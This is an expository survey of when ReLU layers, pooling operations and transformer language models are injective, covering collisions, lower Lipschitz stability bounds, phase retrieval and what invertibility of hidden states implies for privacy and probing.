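# Injectivity of ReLU layers, pooling and transformer language models, and what it implies about representations

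## What it means for a network to be injective

A function is injective, or one-to-one, if it sends different inputs to different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, since an output of 14 can only come from an input of 7. Squaring is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9. A neural network is a function made of a long chain of simpler ones. Some common operations in the chain can give the same output for different inputs, such as replacing every negative number with zero or keeping only the largest number in a group. The whole network may still be injective, depending on its weights, its width and which inputs it can receive.

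The question came up first in inverse problems, where someone has the output of a process, such as a scanner's measurements, and wants the input that produced it. If two different images give the same measurements, no method can determine which one produced them. A similar problem arises in generative models, which turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021) point out that computing the probability of an image from its code makes sense only if the image has a single code.

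Interest in whether language models are injective often comes from concerns about privacy. A phone may run the first layers of a model and send only the resulting numbers to a server. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) gives this as one case where people treat the numbers as a barrier between the server and the text. If the numbers determine the text, the barrier is weak. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes any system that caches or transmits such numbers as handling a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. Injectivity also matters for interpreting the results of a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a probe fails to find something about the input, missing information cannot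 be the reason.

### Collisions, preimages and the set of inputs

A function $f$ is injective on a set $X$ of inputs when it sends different inputs in $X$ to different outputs. A collision is a pair of different inputs $x$ and $x'$ in $X$ with $f(x) = f(x')$, so $f$ is injective on $X$ exactly when $X$ contains no collision. The range is the set of outputs that $f$ produces from $X$, and the preimage of an output $y$ is the set of all inputs in $X$ that $f$ sends to $y$. Injectivity is therefore equivalent to every output in the range having a preimage with exactly one member. An injective $f$ has an inverse on its range, a function $g$ with $g(f(x)) = x$ for every $x$ in $X$. This $g$ is usually called a left inverse, though *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) calls it a right inverse.

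Whether the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, is injective depends on the set $X$ of inputs. On the whole real line it is not injective, since −1 and −5 both map to 0. The preimage of 0 is the set of all numbers less than or equal to 0, the preimage of 2 is just 2, and the preimage of −1 is empty. On the positive numbers, ReLU leaves every input unchanged, so it is injective.

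Papers on injectivity consider different sets of inputs. In *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, Freeman and Haider (2025) use a different domain for each of three related problems. For ReLU layers, they allow every vector in $\mathbb{R}^n$. For clipping, where a device records any value beyond a threshold as the threshold itself, they allow only vectors of length at most one, because very large inputs would saturate the measurements. For phase retrieval, where a device records magnitudes and loses signs, they count $x$ and $-x$ as the same input, because both produce the same magnitudes. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) considers a ball and the part of that ball with no negative coordinates. Such restrictions can arise naturally, since, as Puthawala and colleagues note, every layer after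 the first in a plain ReLU network receives only non-negative inputs unless a normalisation step intervenes.

A function that is injective on a set is also injective on every subset of it, so a proof of injectivity on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$ covers any data the network might receive. A network that is not injective on $\mathbb{R}^n$ may still be injective on the data it receives in practice, because the inputs that share an output may never occur in that data.

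### ReLU layers and pooling

A ReLU layer takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, computes $Wx + b$ with an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$, and sets every negative coordinate of the result to zero. Each of the $m$ coordinates is a neuron, which is active for a given $x$ if its value in $Wx + b$ is positive. The ratio $m/n$ is the layer's width ratio.

Suppose $n = m = 2$, the biases are zero and $W$ is the identity matrix. Then the layer maps both $(-1, 3)$ and $(-4, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$. It has collisions on $\mathbb{R}^2$, but none on the set of vectors whose coordinates are all positive.

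Now suppose the input is a single number and the layer has two neurons with weights 1 and −1, so that $x$ goes to $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$. The input 3 gives $(3, 0)$ and −3 gives $(0, 3)$. This layer is injective on the whole real line, and its inverse subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The inverse is defined only on the layer's range. For example, no input produces $(1, 1)$. Subtracting its coordinates gives 0, but the layer sends 0 to $(0, 0)$. The second neuron preserves the information about negative inputs that ReLU removes from the first. More generally, a ReLU layer can be injective on $\mathbb{R}^n$ if it is wide enough and has suitable weights.

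Trained layers can be far from injective. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) took a network whose first layer had 100 ReLU neurons and altered an image of a handwritten 3 until it looked like a 6 and, separately, like a 4. All three images gave identical first-layer outputs. ReLU was not the only cause, because standard images of this kind have 784 pixels and any linear map from 784 numbers to 100 already sends some different inputs to the same output.

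Pooling replaces a group of numbers with a single summary number. The pairs $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ both have maximum 3, $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$ both have mean 2, and $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have Euclidean norm 5. So pooling over two or more arbitrary numbers always has collisions by itself. But networks usually pool the output of an earlier linear map, which may have put information about the same input into several groups. In the two-neuron layer above, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the maximum of $(x, 0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is the maximum of $(-x, 0)$, so the layer is an injective case of max pooling.

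### Transformers as maps from prompts

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. The input, or prompt, has at most $K$ tokens, where $K$ is fixed. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the model adds another vector that depends on the token's position. This gives one vector per position, called a hidden state, which the model updates in a series of blocks.

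Each block first applies attention, which adds to the vector at each position a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. The weights are positive, sum to one, and depend on inner products between linearly transformed vectors. This attention is called causal because no position uses information from later ones. A small feed-forward network then updates each position separately; it may use ReLU or a smooth relative such as GELU. Before each of these two steps, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the average of its coordinates, dividing by roughly their standard deviation, and then applying a learned rescaling and shift.

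The last-token state is the hidden vector at the final position of the prompt. The model predicts the next token from this vector, and under causal attention only the final position can attend to the whole prompt. When Nikolaou and colleagues claim that language models are injective, they mean that the map from prompts to last-token states is injective.

Normalisation merges some vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$. It subtracts the average, so $(1, 3)$ and $(11, 13)$ come out the same. A language model can still be injective, because its inputs are prompts rather than arbitrary vectors. With a vocabulary of three tokens and prompts of at most two, there are $3 + 9 = 12$ possible inputs. A real model has far more, but still finitely many, and their embeddings are isolated points. Normalisation makes two prompts collide only if their vectors happen to differ only in something it removes, such as the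 average.

Likewise, most vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$ are not the hidden state of any prompt. Engineers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden states, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting states. If so, the question of which text a steered state encodes has no answer, just as no input to the two-neuron layer gives $(1, 1)$.

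### Existence, stability, computation and use

Injectivity determines whether an inverse exists. People often confuse this with whether the inverse is robust to small errors, whether anyone can compute it, or whether a given decoder can use the information.

An injective function can have an unstable inverse, as with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor such as 0.01. It is injective on the real line, but it sends −1 and −2 to −0.01 and −0.02, and a device that keeps one decimal place records both as zero. Behrmann and colleagues describe such activations as swapping exact collisions for an unstable inverse. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) similarly notes in a footnote that if formal injectivity were the only goal, one could switch to leaky ReLU and reduce the problem to a question about matrices, and that the stability of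 the inverse might then be the interesting quantity.

The usual measure of stability is the lower Lipschitz constant, the largest $c$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \ge c\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in } X.$$

For a matrix with no collisions, $c$ is the smallest singular value, the least factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Suppose we observe $f(x)$ with an error of at most $\delta$ and pick any candidate $x'$ whose output is also within $\delta$ of the observation. The two outputs are at most $2\delta$ apart, so $x'$ is at most $2\delta/c$ from $x$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.04 when $c = 0.5$ and 20 when $c = 0.001$. An injective function can have $c = 0$. Cubing, for example, is injective on the real line, but it shrinks distances between inputs near zero by an unbounded factor. Freeman and Haider therefore require a positive $c$ as well as injectivity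 before they call recovery numerically stable. The constant also depends on $X$. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) studies stability locally because $c$ can be very small for the whole domain.

A simpler measure for a finite set of prompts is the separation margin, the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in the set. Von Strauss proves that errors smaller than half the margin cannot give two prompts the same hidden state. If the two closest states are 0.02 apart, an error below 0.01 in each leaves them distinct.

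Computing the input from the output is a separate difficulty. For one ReLU layer, each positive output gives a linear equation in $x$ and each zero output gives a linear inequality. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) solves this system by linear programming, a standard and fast method. For deeper ReLU networks, the same paper shows that deciding whether any input fits a given output is NP-complete. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that exact inversion takes time exponential in the size of the latent code, assuming a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability. These are worst-case results, so special cases may still be easy.

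An injective map on a finite set of prompts can always be inverted in principle by trying every prompt. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ prompts of ten tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski note that injectivity guarantees one correct answer and that the difficulty is finding it efficiently. In their experiments on GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, the rate of exact recovery depended heavily on how long and how widely they searched, even though the map stayed the same.

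Whether information in a representation is usable depends on the decoder. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the property of interest is whether the input is odd, and the decoder can only compare a number with a threshold. If the representation is the input itself, the decoder fails, because no threshold separates 0 and 2 from 1 and 3. If the representation instead maps 0, 2, 1 and 3 to 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, a threshold of 1.5 works. Both representations are injective, so both determine whether the input is odd. They differ in usable information, which is the information about a property that a given family of decoders can extract.

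### "Almost surely" and "measure zero"

Many results about injectivity allow exceptions that are negligible in a precise sense. For example, suppose the model $f(x) = ax + bx^2$ has parameters $a$ and $b$ and only two possible inputs, 1 and 2. The outputs are $a + b$ and $2a + 4b$, which are equal exactly when $a = -3b$. The parameter choices that cause a collision therefore form a straight line in the $(a, b)$ plane. A line has zero area, so if $a$ and $b$ are drawn at random from a probability density on the plane, the probability of a collision is zero.

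The line has measure zero (zero area here, zero volume with more parameters), and the toy model is injective almost surely, which means with probability one. Exceptions still exist, such as $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, where both outputs are 2.

With twelve inputs instead of two, there are 66 pairs and so at most 66 lines, whose total area is still zero. But if the inputs are all the real numbers, the lines cover nearly the whole $(a, b)$ plane, because whenever $b$ is not zero the graph of $f$ is a parabola and $f$ takes the same value at two different inputs. This is why von Strauss stresses that the transformer results concern a finite set of prompts. Almost sure injectivity also puts no lower limit on the separation margin, since a random choice of $a$ and $b$ can land very close to a line. With $a = 3.001$ and $b = -1$, for example, the outputs for the original two inputs are 2.001 and 2.002.

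### What the evidence is about

Some theorems concern given weights. Puthawala and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer with zero biases is injective on $\mathbb{R}^n$ exactly when, for every input $x$, the rows of $W$ that have non-negative inner product with $x$ span $\mathbb{R}^n$. Checking this condition settles whether a particular layer is injective, although the obvious method can take exponential time. Other theorems concern random weights, with the entries of $W$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and whether the probability of injectivity tends to zero or one as the layer grows with its width ratio fixed. These theorems describe a typical large layer before training, but training moves the weights away from that distribution.

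For transformers, both von Strauss and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the map from prompts to last-token states is injective for almost all parameters. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that training preserves this. These theorems do not prove that a particular model is injective, because any single setting of the weights has measure zero and so could be an exception. Tests on trained models examine the weights that people use, but only on a sample of prompts. von Strauss started from 100,000 texts and says that finding no collisions among them supports injectivity on the full set without proving it. Nikolaou and colleagues count over 34 billion pairs of prompts for one of the Gemma models they tested, even when each prompt is a single token.

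Researchers who debate interpretation mostly take injectivity as given, but disagree about how much it implies about what a representation encodes.

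## How stable the inverse of a ReLU layer is

A ReLU layer can be injective and still have an inverse that turns small errors in the output into large errors in the input. Take a layer on $\mathbb{R}^2$ with zero biases and four neurons, whose weights are $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 0.001)$ and $(0, -0.001)$. It scales the second coordinate by 0.001 and then applies the injective map $x \mapsto (\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ to each coordinate, so the layer is injective. But the inputs $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -5)$, which are 10 apart, give $(0, 0, 0.005, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 0.005)$, which are about 0.007 apart. Someone who knows the output only to within 0.01 cannot tell which of the two inputs produced it.

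The lower Lipschitz constant $c$ limits how far noise can move the recovered input. If noise of size $e$ turns the output of $x$ into the output of another input $x'$, then $x'$ is at most $e/c$ from $x$. (The earlier limit of $2e/c$ also covers noisy vectors that are not outputs of the layer.) In this example $c$ is about 0.0007, so noise of size 0.01 can move the recovered input by about 14.

A general layer $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ divides $\mathbb{R}^n$ into finitely many regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, and the layer multiplies $x$ by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the rows of $W$ that are active at $x$, and let $\sigma_*$ be the smallest value of $\sigma(x)$ over all regions. If the layer is injective, the active rows span the input space in every region, since otherwise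 a small step at right angles to all of them would leave the output unchanged. So $\sigma_*$ is positive.

The constant $c$ cannot exceed $\sigma_*$. If two inputs lie inside the worst region and differ in the direction its matrix stretches least, their outputs are exactly $\sigma_*$ times as far apart as the inputs. How far $c$ can fall below $\sigma_*$ is harder to determine, because two inputs may lie in different regions.

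### Two inputs with different active neurons

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, gave an early answer, which was that $c$ does not fall below $\sigma_*$ at all:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \ge \sigma_* \|x - x'\|.$$

Their formula restricts each matrix to the span of its active rows, but this makes no difference for an injective layer, where that span is the whole space. When $x$ and $x'$ activate the same neurons, the inequality follows from the definition of a singular value. In the other case, the output of a neuron active at only one of the two inputs changes by no more than its value before rectification does, but Bruna and colleagues assumed that it changes by at least as much. For example, if the value before rectification is 1 at $x$ and −1 at $x'$, it changes by 2, but the output goes from 1 to 0 and changes by only 1.

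The two-neuron layer is a counterexample to the claim. For positive $x$ only the first neuron is active, with weight 1, and for negative $x$ only the second is, with weight −1. Each piece preserves distances, so $\sigma_* = 1$. But the inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart, while their outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are only $\sqrt{2}$ apart, a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. This is the smallest ratio for any pair, because for inputs $s$ and $-t$ on opposite sides of zero the ratio is $\sqrt{s^2 + t^2}/(s + t)$, which is smallest when $s = t$. So $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$, which is less than $\sigma_*$.

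The outputs of this layer form an L made of the two positive half-axes. The path along the L from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ has length 2, the same as the distance between the corresponding inputs. But noise can move an output off the L and straight from one point to the other, a distance of only $\sqrt{2}$.

Puthawala and colleagues corrected the bound. For an injective layer with $m$ neurons and zero biases, they proved

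$$c \ge \frac{\sigma_*}{\sqrt{2m}}.$$

The proof follows the straight segment from $x$ to $x'$ and adds up the changes in the layer's output across the regions it crosses. Each neuron's value before rectification changes at a constant rate along the segment, so each neuron switches on or off at most once and the segment crosses at most $m$ boundaries. The neurons that switch at a single boundary all have parallel or opposite rows, and the situation is the same as in the two-neuron layer. The inequality $a^2 + b^2 \ge \frac{1}{2}(a + b)^2$ then gives a loss of at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

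The factor $\sqrt{m}$ comes from adding the steps together. Each output coordinate only rises or only falls along the segment, so the steps never cancel. But they can point in different directions, and $k$ equal steps at right angles to one another end only $\sqrt{k}$ step lengths from where they started. The proof allows for a change of direction at every boundary.

This guarantee gets weaker as a layer gets wider. With 5,000 neurons it is $\sigma_*/100$, even though extra neurons can only add to the distance between two outputs. Freeman and Haider removed the dependence on $m$, confirming an earlier conjecture that a 2 could replace it in the formula. For any injective ReLU layer, with or without biases,

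$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_* \le c \le \sigma_*.$$

Their proof ignores all the regions along the segment except the one at its midpoint $z = (x + x')/2$. Consider a neuron whose value before rectification is $u$ at $x$ and $v$ at $x'$. Its value at the midpoint is $(u + v)/2$. If that is at least zero, $u$ and $v$ cannot both be negative. If neither is negative, the output changes by the full $|u - v|$. If $u$ is positive and $v$ negative, then $u$ is at least as large as $|v|$, so the output changes by $u$, which is at least half of $u + |v| = |u - v|$. Every neuron active at the midpoint therefore keeps at least half of its linear change. Adding up the squares over these neurons, and dropping all the others, gives

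$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\,\sigma(z)^2\,\|x - x'\|^2.$$

One intermediate line of the published proof sums over every neuron active at either input, but the factor of one half doesn't hold for some of those neurons. Summing only over neurons active at the midpoint of the two inputs fixes the step without changing the result.

For the two-neuron layer, this last inequality holds with equality. The midpoint of 1 and −1 is 0, where both neurons have value zero. Freeman and Haider count such neurons as active. The two rows together have singular value $\sqrt{2}$, and half of that is $1/\sqrt{2}$.

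So $\sigma_*$ determines $c$ to within a factor of two. Freeman and Haider show that stacking any full-rank matrix $B$ on top of $-B$ gives a layer with $c = \sigma_*/\sqrt{2}$, so the best general constant is at most $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Its exact value, between 0.5 and 0.71, is still unknown, but they consider earlier numerical experiments strong evidence for 0.5.

An injective ReLU layer on $\mathbb{R}^n$ therefore has a positive $c$, unlike cubing. In practice, the gap between 0.5 and 0.71 matters much less than the size of $\sigma_*$, which can be tiny and is hard to compute because the number of regions can grow exponentially. Any input $x$ in the interior of a region gives an upper bound on $c$, since $c \le \sigma(x)$ there. Sampling inputs can therefore show that a layer is unstable, but not that it is stable, because $\sigma$ may be smaller in regions that were not sampled.

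The midpoint argument also helps when the data come from a convex set, such as a ball. The midpoint of two inputs is then in the set too, so only the regions that meet the set can affect the bound. This may not hold if the set isn't convex. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* also considers a ball with a smaller ball removed from its centre, to exclude very small inputs. The midpoint of two opposite points is then in the hole, so the bound depends on neurons that are active where there are no data.

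### How switching off a neuron makes a layer unstable

A layer's full weight matrix can be well conditioned even when $\sigma_*$ is very small. Suppose three of its rows are $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.01)$ and $(0, 1)$, which together have a smallest singular value of about 1. At the input $(1, -1)$ the third neuron is inactive. The two remaining rows point in almost the same direction, and their smallest singular value is about 0.007. They still span the plane, so they determine the input, but their outputs barely depend on its second coordinate.

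Behrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose ReLU removes a row $a$ that lies in the span of the $M$ remaining rows, and the inner product of each remaining row with $a$ has absolute value at most $\epsilon\|a\|/\sqrt{M}$. Then the smallest non-zero singular value of the remaining matrix is at most $\epsilon$. They prove this by multiplying the remaining matrix by the unit vector $a/\|a\|$, which gives a vector of norm at most $\epsilon$.

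The lemma also suggests why a wider layer can have a more stable inverse. When many rows remain, at least a few are likely to overlap appreciably with the one that ReLU removed. The condition then holds only for a large $\epsilon$, so the lemma no longer implies a small singular value.

### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope $\alpha$ for negative numbers, is itself injective, so a leaky layer is injective whenever $W$ has full column rank. A square invertible matrix is therefore enough, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer needs at least twice as many neurons as inputs. To see why, suppose the biases are zero and $x$ lies inside a region. No neuron is then active at both $x$ and $-x$, yet the active rows must span the input space at each of them.

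The inverse of a leaky ReLU layer can be unstable. For example, a single neuron with weight 1 and slope $\alpha = 0.01$ for negative inputs has $c = 0.01$, so inverting it can amplify an error a hundredfold. More generally, leaky ReLU multiplies the difference between two numbers by at least $\alpha$, so $c \ge \alpha\,\sigma(W)$, where $\sigma(W)$ is the smallest singular value of the whole matrix.

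A leaky layer need not be this unstable. Puthawala and colleagues point out that if $W$ would make an ordinary ReLU layer injective, the leaky version has the same stability guarantee, whatever the slope. This is because two leaky outputs are at least as far apart in each coordinate as the corresponding ReLU outputs. For the two-neuron layer with slope 0.01, the inputs 1 and −1 give $(1, -0.01)$ and $(-0.01, 1)$, and $c$ is $1.01/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, about 71 times its value for the single leaky neuron. The width that makes an ordinary ReLU layer injective is therefore still useful in a leaky layer, because it provides stability.

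### How errors grow with depth

If one layer keeps its outputs at least $c_1$ times as far apart as its inputs, and the next layer does the same with $c_2$, the two together have a lower Lipschitz constant of at least $c_1 c_2$. Ten layers with $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$ each are therefore guaranteed a combined constant of only $(1/\sqrt{2})^{10} = 1/32$, which allows an error in the final output to be up to 32 times larger in the recovered input.

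The product is only a lower bound on the composite's constant. The composite reaches it only if the pair of inputs whose distance the first layer shrinks most, relative to the original distance, becomes the pair that the second layer shrinks most, and so on through the network, which is often impossible. Suppose each layer's weight matrix is the identity $I$ stacked on $-I$, so that each layer doubles the width and has $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$ on its full input space. The first layer turns each number into a pair of non-negative numbers. Every later layer therefore receives only non-negative inputs, which it copies and pads with zeros, preserving distances exactly. The constant for all ten layers is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 23 times the product.

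The product can be zero even for a network with a stable inverse. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of an injective layer followed by a ReLU layer whose matrix is the identity. On the full space, the second layer maps some different inputs to the same output, so its constant there is zero. But it receives only non-negative vectors from the first layer and leaves them unchanged.

In other networks the product is exact. For example, ten leaky ReLU neurons in a row, each with weight 1 and slope 0.01, map −1 to $-10^{-20}$, and inverting each layer multiplies the error by 100.

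Behrmann and colleagues explain why it is difficult to prevent the decay by choosing each layer's matrix to undo the previous layer's distortion. The earlier layers act as a different matrix in each region, so a correction that suits one region may not suit another. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, do not solve the problem either, because ReLU sets some of the rows to zero and the columns of the resulting matrix are generally no longer orthogonal.

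Puthawala and colleagues also prove that an injective ReLU network can approximate any continuous function from a bounded set in $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$ as closely as desired, provided $m \ge 2n + 1$. They derive a lower Lipschitz constant for this network that contains the factor $\varepsilon^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted approximation error. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten inputs, this factor alone is $10^{-10}$, so the general construction may guarantee very little stability. This too is only a guarantee, and a particular network may be far more stable.

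### Measurements on trained networks

Behrmann and colleagues measured invertibility and stability in small trained networks. The first network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose images have 784 pixels. They gave its first layer 3,500 ReLU neurons, a width ratio of about 4.5, so that a typical image would activate roughly 784 of them. For each test image, they counted the active neurons and used linear programming to check whether the set of inputs with the same first-layer output was bounded.

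Each image that activated fewer than 723 neurons shared its output with an unbounded set of inputs. For images that activated 723 to 783 neurons, this set was bounded for some and unbounded for others. With 784 or more active neurons, the output was assumed to determine the image. Some test images activated fewer than 784, so the trained layer is not injective on $\mathbb{R}^{784}$ and its lower Lipschitz constant there is zero. Where the set was bounded, however, the active neurons fixed the image so closely that any remaining changes were imperceptible.

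To study stability, they trained two convolutional networks, one wide and one thin, on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs with $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers each. The networks had no pooling, residual connections or batch normalisation, to match the theory. For each of 50 test images, they computed the matrix that describes how the network up to a given layer acts near that image. They found all the singular values of each matrix, then took medians over the images.

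In the wide network, ReLU by itself did little to destabilize the inverse. In layers 2 and 5, the singular values just after ReLU were only slightly smaller than those just before it. The paper's lemma allows a sharp drop, but none appeared, which the paper attributes to the redundancy of the wide layers.

Depth had a clearer effect. Over the first five layers, the largest singular value grew and the small ones shrank significantly. The matrix therefore stretched some directions increasingly more than others, which made the inverse less stable. At layer 6, the number of non-zero singular values fell sharply because that layer reduces the size of the representation and ReLU removes further rows.

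The thin network had a similar loss at layer 5. Its smallest singular values there fell to zero, which lowered the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero one. Behrmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and information loss. The remaining directions are easier to recover only because the network discarded the difficult ones, and $c = 0$ if the discarded directions are counted.

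These measurements describe the network near 50 images and can only give upper limits on $c$. For a single ReLU layer, knowing the worst region would be enough to find $c$ to within a factor of two, but this isn't true of deeper networks. If a second layer adds the two outputs of the two-neuron layer, the result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so every singular value is 1, yet it sends 1 and −1 to the same output. One method for training generative models keeps the smallest singular value away from zero at the training examples. Puthawala and colleagues call this necessary for injectivity but not sufficient.

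The networks were also small and date from 2018, and Behrmann and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They mention one larger network, i-RevNet, which Jacobsen and colleagues designed to be invertible up to its last layer. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It has no collisions before the last layer, but its inverse is strongly unstable because large changes to an image in many directions barely alter the output.

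## When pooling can be inverted

A pool by itself loses information, but in most networks a linear map produces the numbers that enter the pools. Each row of the map's matrix is a filter, and the filter's response is its inner product with the input. With enough filters, the pool outputs together can determine the input.

### Recovery from absolute values

The simplest pools each output the absolute value of a single filter's response. Recovering the input from such outputs is the phase retrieval problem. Suppose the filters are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the outputs $|x_1|$, $|x_2|$ and $|x_1 + x_2|$ are 3, 1 and 2. The first two outputs leave four candidates, $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(-3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The third rules out the two whose coordinates have the same sign, because their sum would have absolute value 4. That leaves $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. No further filter can separate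 these, since $x$ and $-x$ always give the same absolute values, so the best possible result is recovery up to sign.

A set of filters allows this if and only if it satisfies the complement condition, which requires that however the filters are split into two groups, at least one group spans $\mathbb{R}^n$. *Saving phase* (Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof. To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose $x$ and $y$ give the same absolute values. The filters whose responses to $x$ and $y$ are equal are orthogonal to $x - y$, and the rest, whose responses are opposite, are orthogonal to $x + y$. If the first group spans the space, then $x = y$, and if the second does, then $x = -y$.

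Conversely, if neither group spans, some non-zero $u$ is orthogonal to the first group and some non-zero $v$ to the second. Each filter is then orthogonal to $u$ or $v$, so $u + v$ and $u - v$ give the same absolute values, although they are neither equal nor opposite. For example, if the only filters are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then $u = (0, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$ give the collision between $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$.

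The condition requires at least $2n - 1$ filters, because one can split $2n - 2$ filters into two groups of $n - 1$, neither of which spans. With $2n - 1$ filters, one group always has at least $n$ members. *Phase Transitions in Phase Retrieval* (2014) points out that it is then enough for every $n$ of the filters to be linearly independent, which is true of almost every choice. An injective ReLU layer needs one more filter, but it also recovers the sign.

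The same splits determine stability. Take the distance between $x$ and $y$ to be the smaller of $\|x - y\|$ and $\|x + y\|$. For a group $S$ of filters, let $\sigma(S)$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix with those rows, or zero if $S$ does not span. Writing $S^c$ for the remaining filters, the lower Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$c^2 \ge \min_S \left(\sigma(S)^2 + \sigma(S^c)^2\right).$$

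Bruna and colleagues take this bound from Balan and Wang. For the three filters above, one worst split separates $(0, 1)$ from $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The last two have $\sigma \approx 0.62$, so $c$ is at least about 0.62.

Bandeira and colleagues use only the better group of each split. If $s$ is the largest number such that every split has a group with $\sigma \ge s$, then $s \le c \le \sqrt{2}\,s$. They also show that random Gaussian filters have such a guarantee with high probability. Freeman and Haider later improved the lower limit slightly by ignoring splits that no pair of inputs produces. For example, suppose the input is a single number and both filters are 1. The split with one filter in each group gives $s = 1$, so $c$ is between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$. But no pair of inputs produces that split, because the two filters always have the same response. They always fall in the same group,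 so $c$ is exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

In finite dimensions, filters that allow recovery up to sign always have a positive $c$. *Phase retrieval in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces* (2016) proves that $c$ is never positive in infinite dimensions, so recovery is never uniformly stable.

### Pools with several filters

Bruna and colleagues extended these results to larger pools. If a pool's $L$ filters have responses $a_1, \dots, a_L$, its output is the $p$-norm

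$$\left(|a_1|^p + \dots + |a_L|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

This is the sum of the absolute values for $p = 1$, the Euclidean norm for $p = 2$, and the largest absolute value for $p = \infty$. When the responses are non-negative, as they are after ReLU, $p = 1$ amounts to average pooling and $p = \infty$ to ordinary max pooling.

A max pool discards the sign of the response with the largest absolute value and which filter produced it. Bruna and colleagues call the list of these filters the switches. Suppose one pool in the plane has the filters $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and another has $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The inputs $(3, -1)$, $(3, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ all give 3 in the first pool and 4 in the second. The switches would distinguish these four inputs, because the first pool's switch depends on which coordinate is larger in absolute value and the second's on whether the coordinates have the same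 sign. Without the switches, further pools have to supply this information.

The inputs with a given list of switches form a cone, since rescaling an input does not change which filters win. Within one cone, the max pools simply output the absolute values of the winning responses, so recovery there is ordinary phase retrieval. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ from different cones, let $J$ be the set of pools in which the same filter wins for both, and $J^c$ the set of the other pools. Bruna and colleagues show that $c^2$ is at least the smallest value, over all pairs of switch lists, of

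$$\min_{S \subseteq J}\left(\sigma(S)^2 + \sigma(J \setminus S)^2\right) + \frac{1}{4L}\min_{S \subseteq J^c}\left(\Lambda(S)^2 + \Lambda(J^c \setminus S)^2\right).$$

The first term is the phase retrieval bound for the filters that win for both inputs. In the second term, $\Lambda(S) = \sigma(S)\sin\beta(S)$. Here $\sigma(S)$ now refers to all the filters in the pools of $S$, and $\beta(S)$ is the smallest angle between a vector of winning responses from one cone and a vector from the other. The second term is therefore large when the two cones produce responses in very different directions.

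Making the pools larger reduces the factor $1/4L$, but it also adds filters, so $\sigma(S)^2$ generally grows roughly in proportion to $L$. The cones also become narrower, and two inputs are less likely to have the same winners. The effect on the bound then depends mainly on the angles. Bruna and colleagues take this to suggest that pools can be enlarged without losing injectivity. Adding more pools of the same size increases the bound as long as the angles do not shrink towards zero.

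The case $p = 1$ reduces to max pooling, because $|a| + |b|$ is the larger of $|a + b|$ and $|a - b|$. In general, a $p = 1$ pool of $L$ filters is a max pool over all their $2^L$ signed sums.

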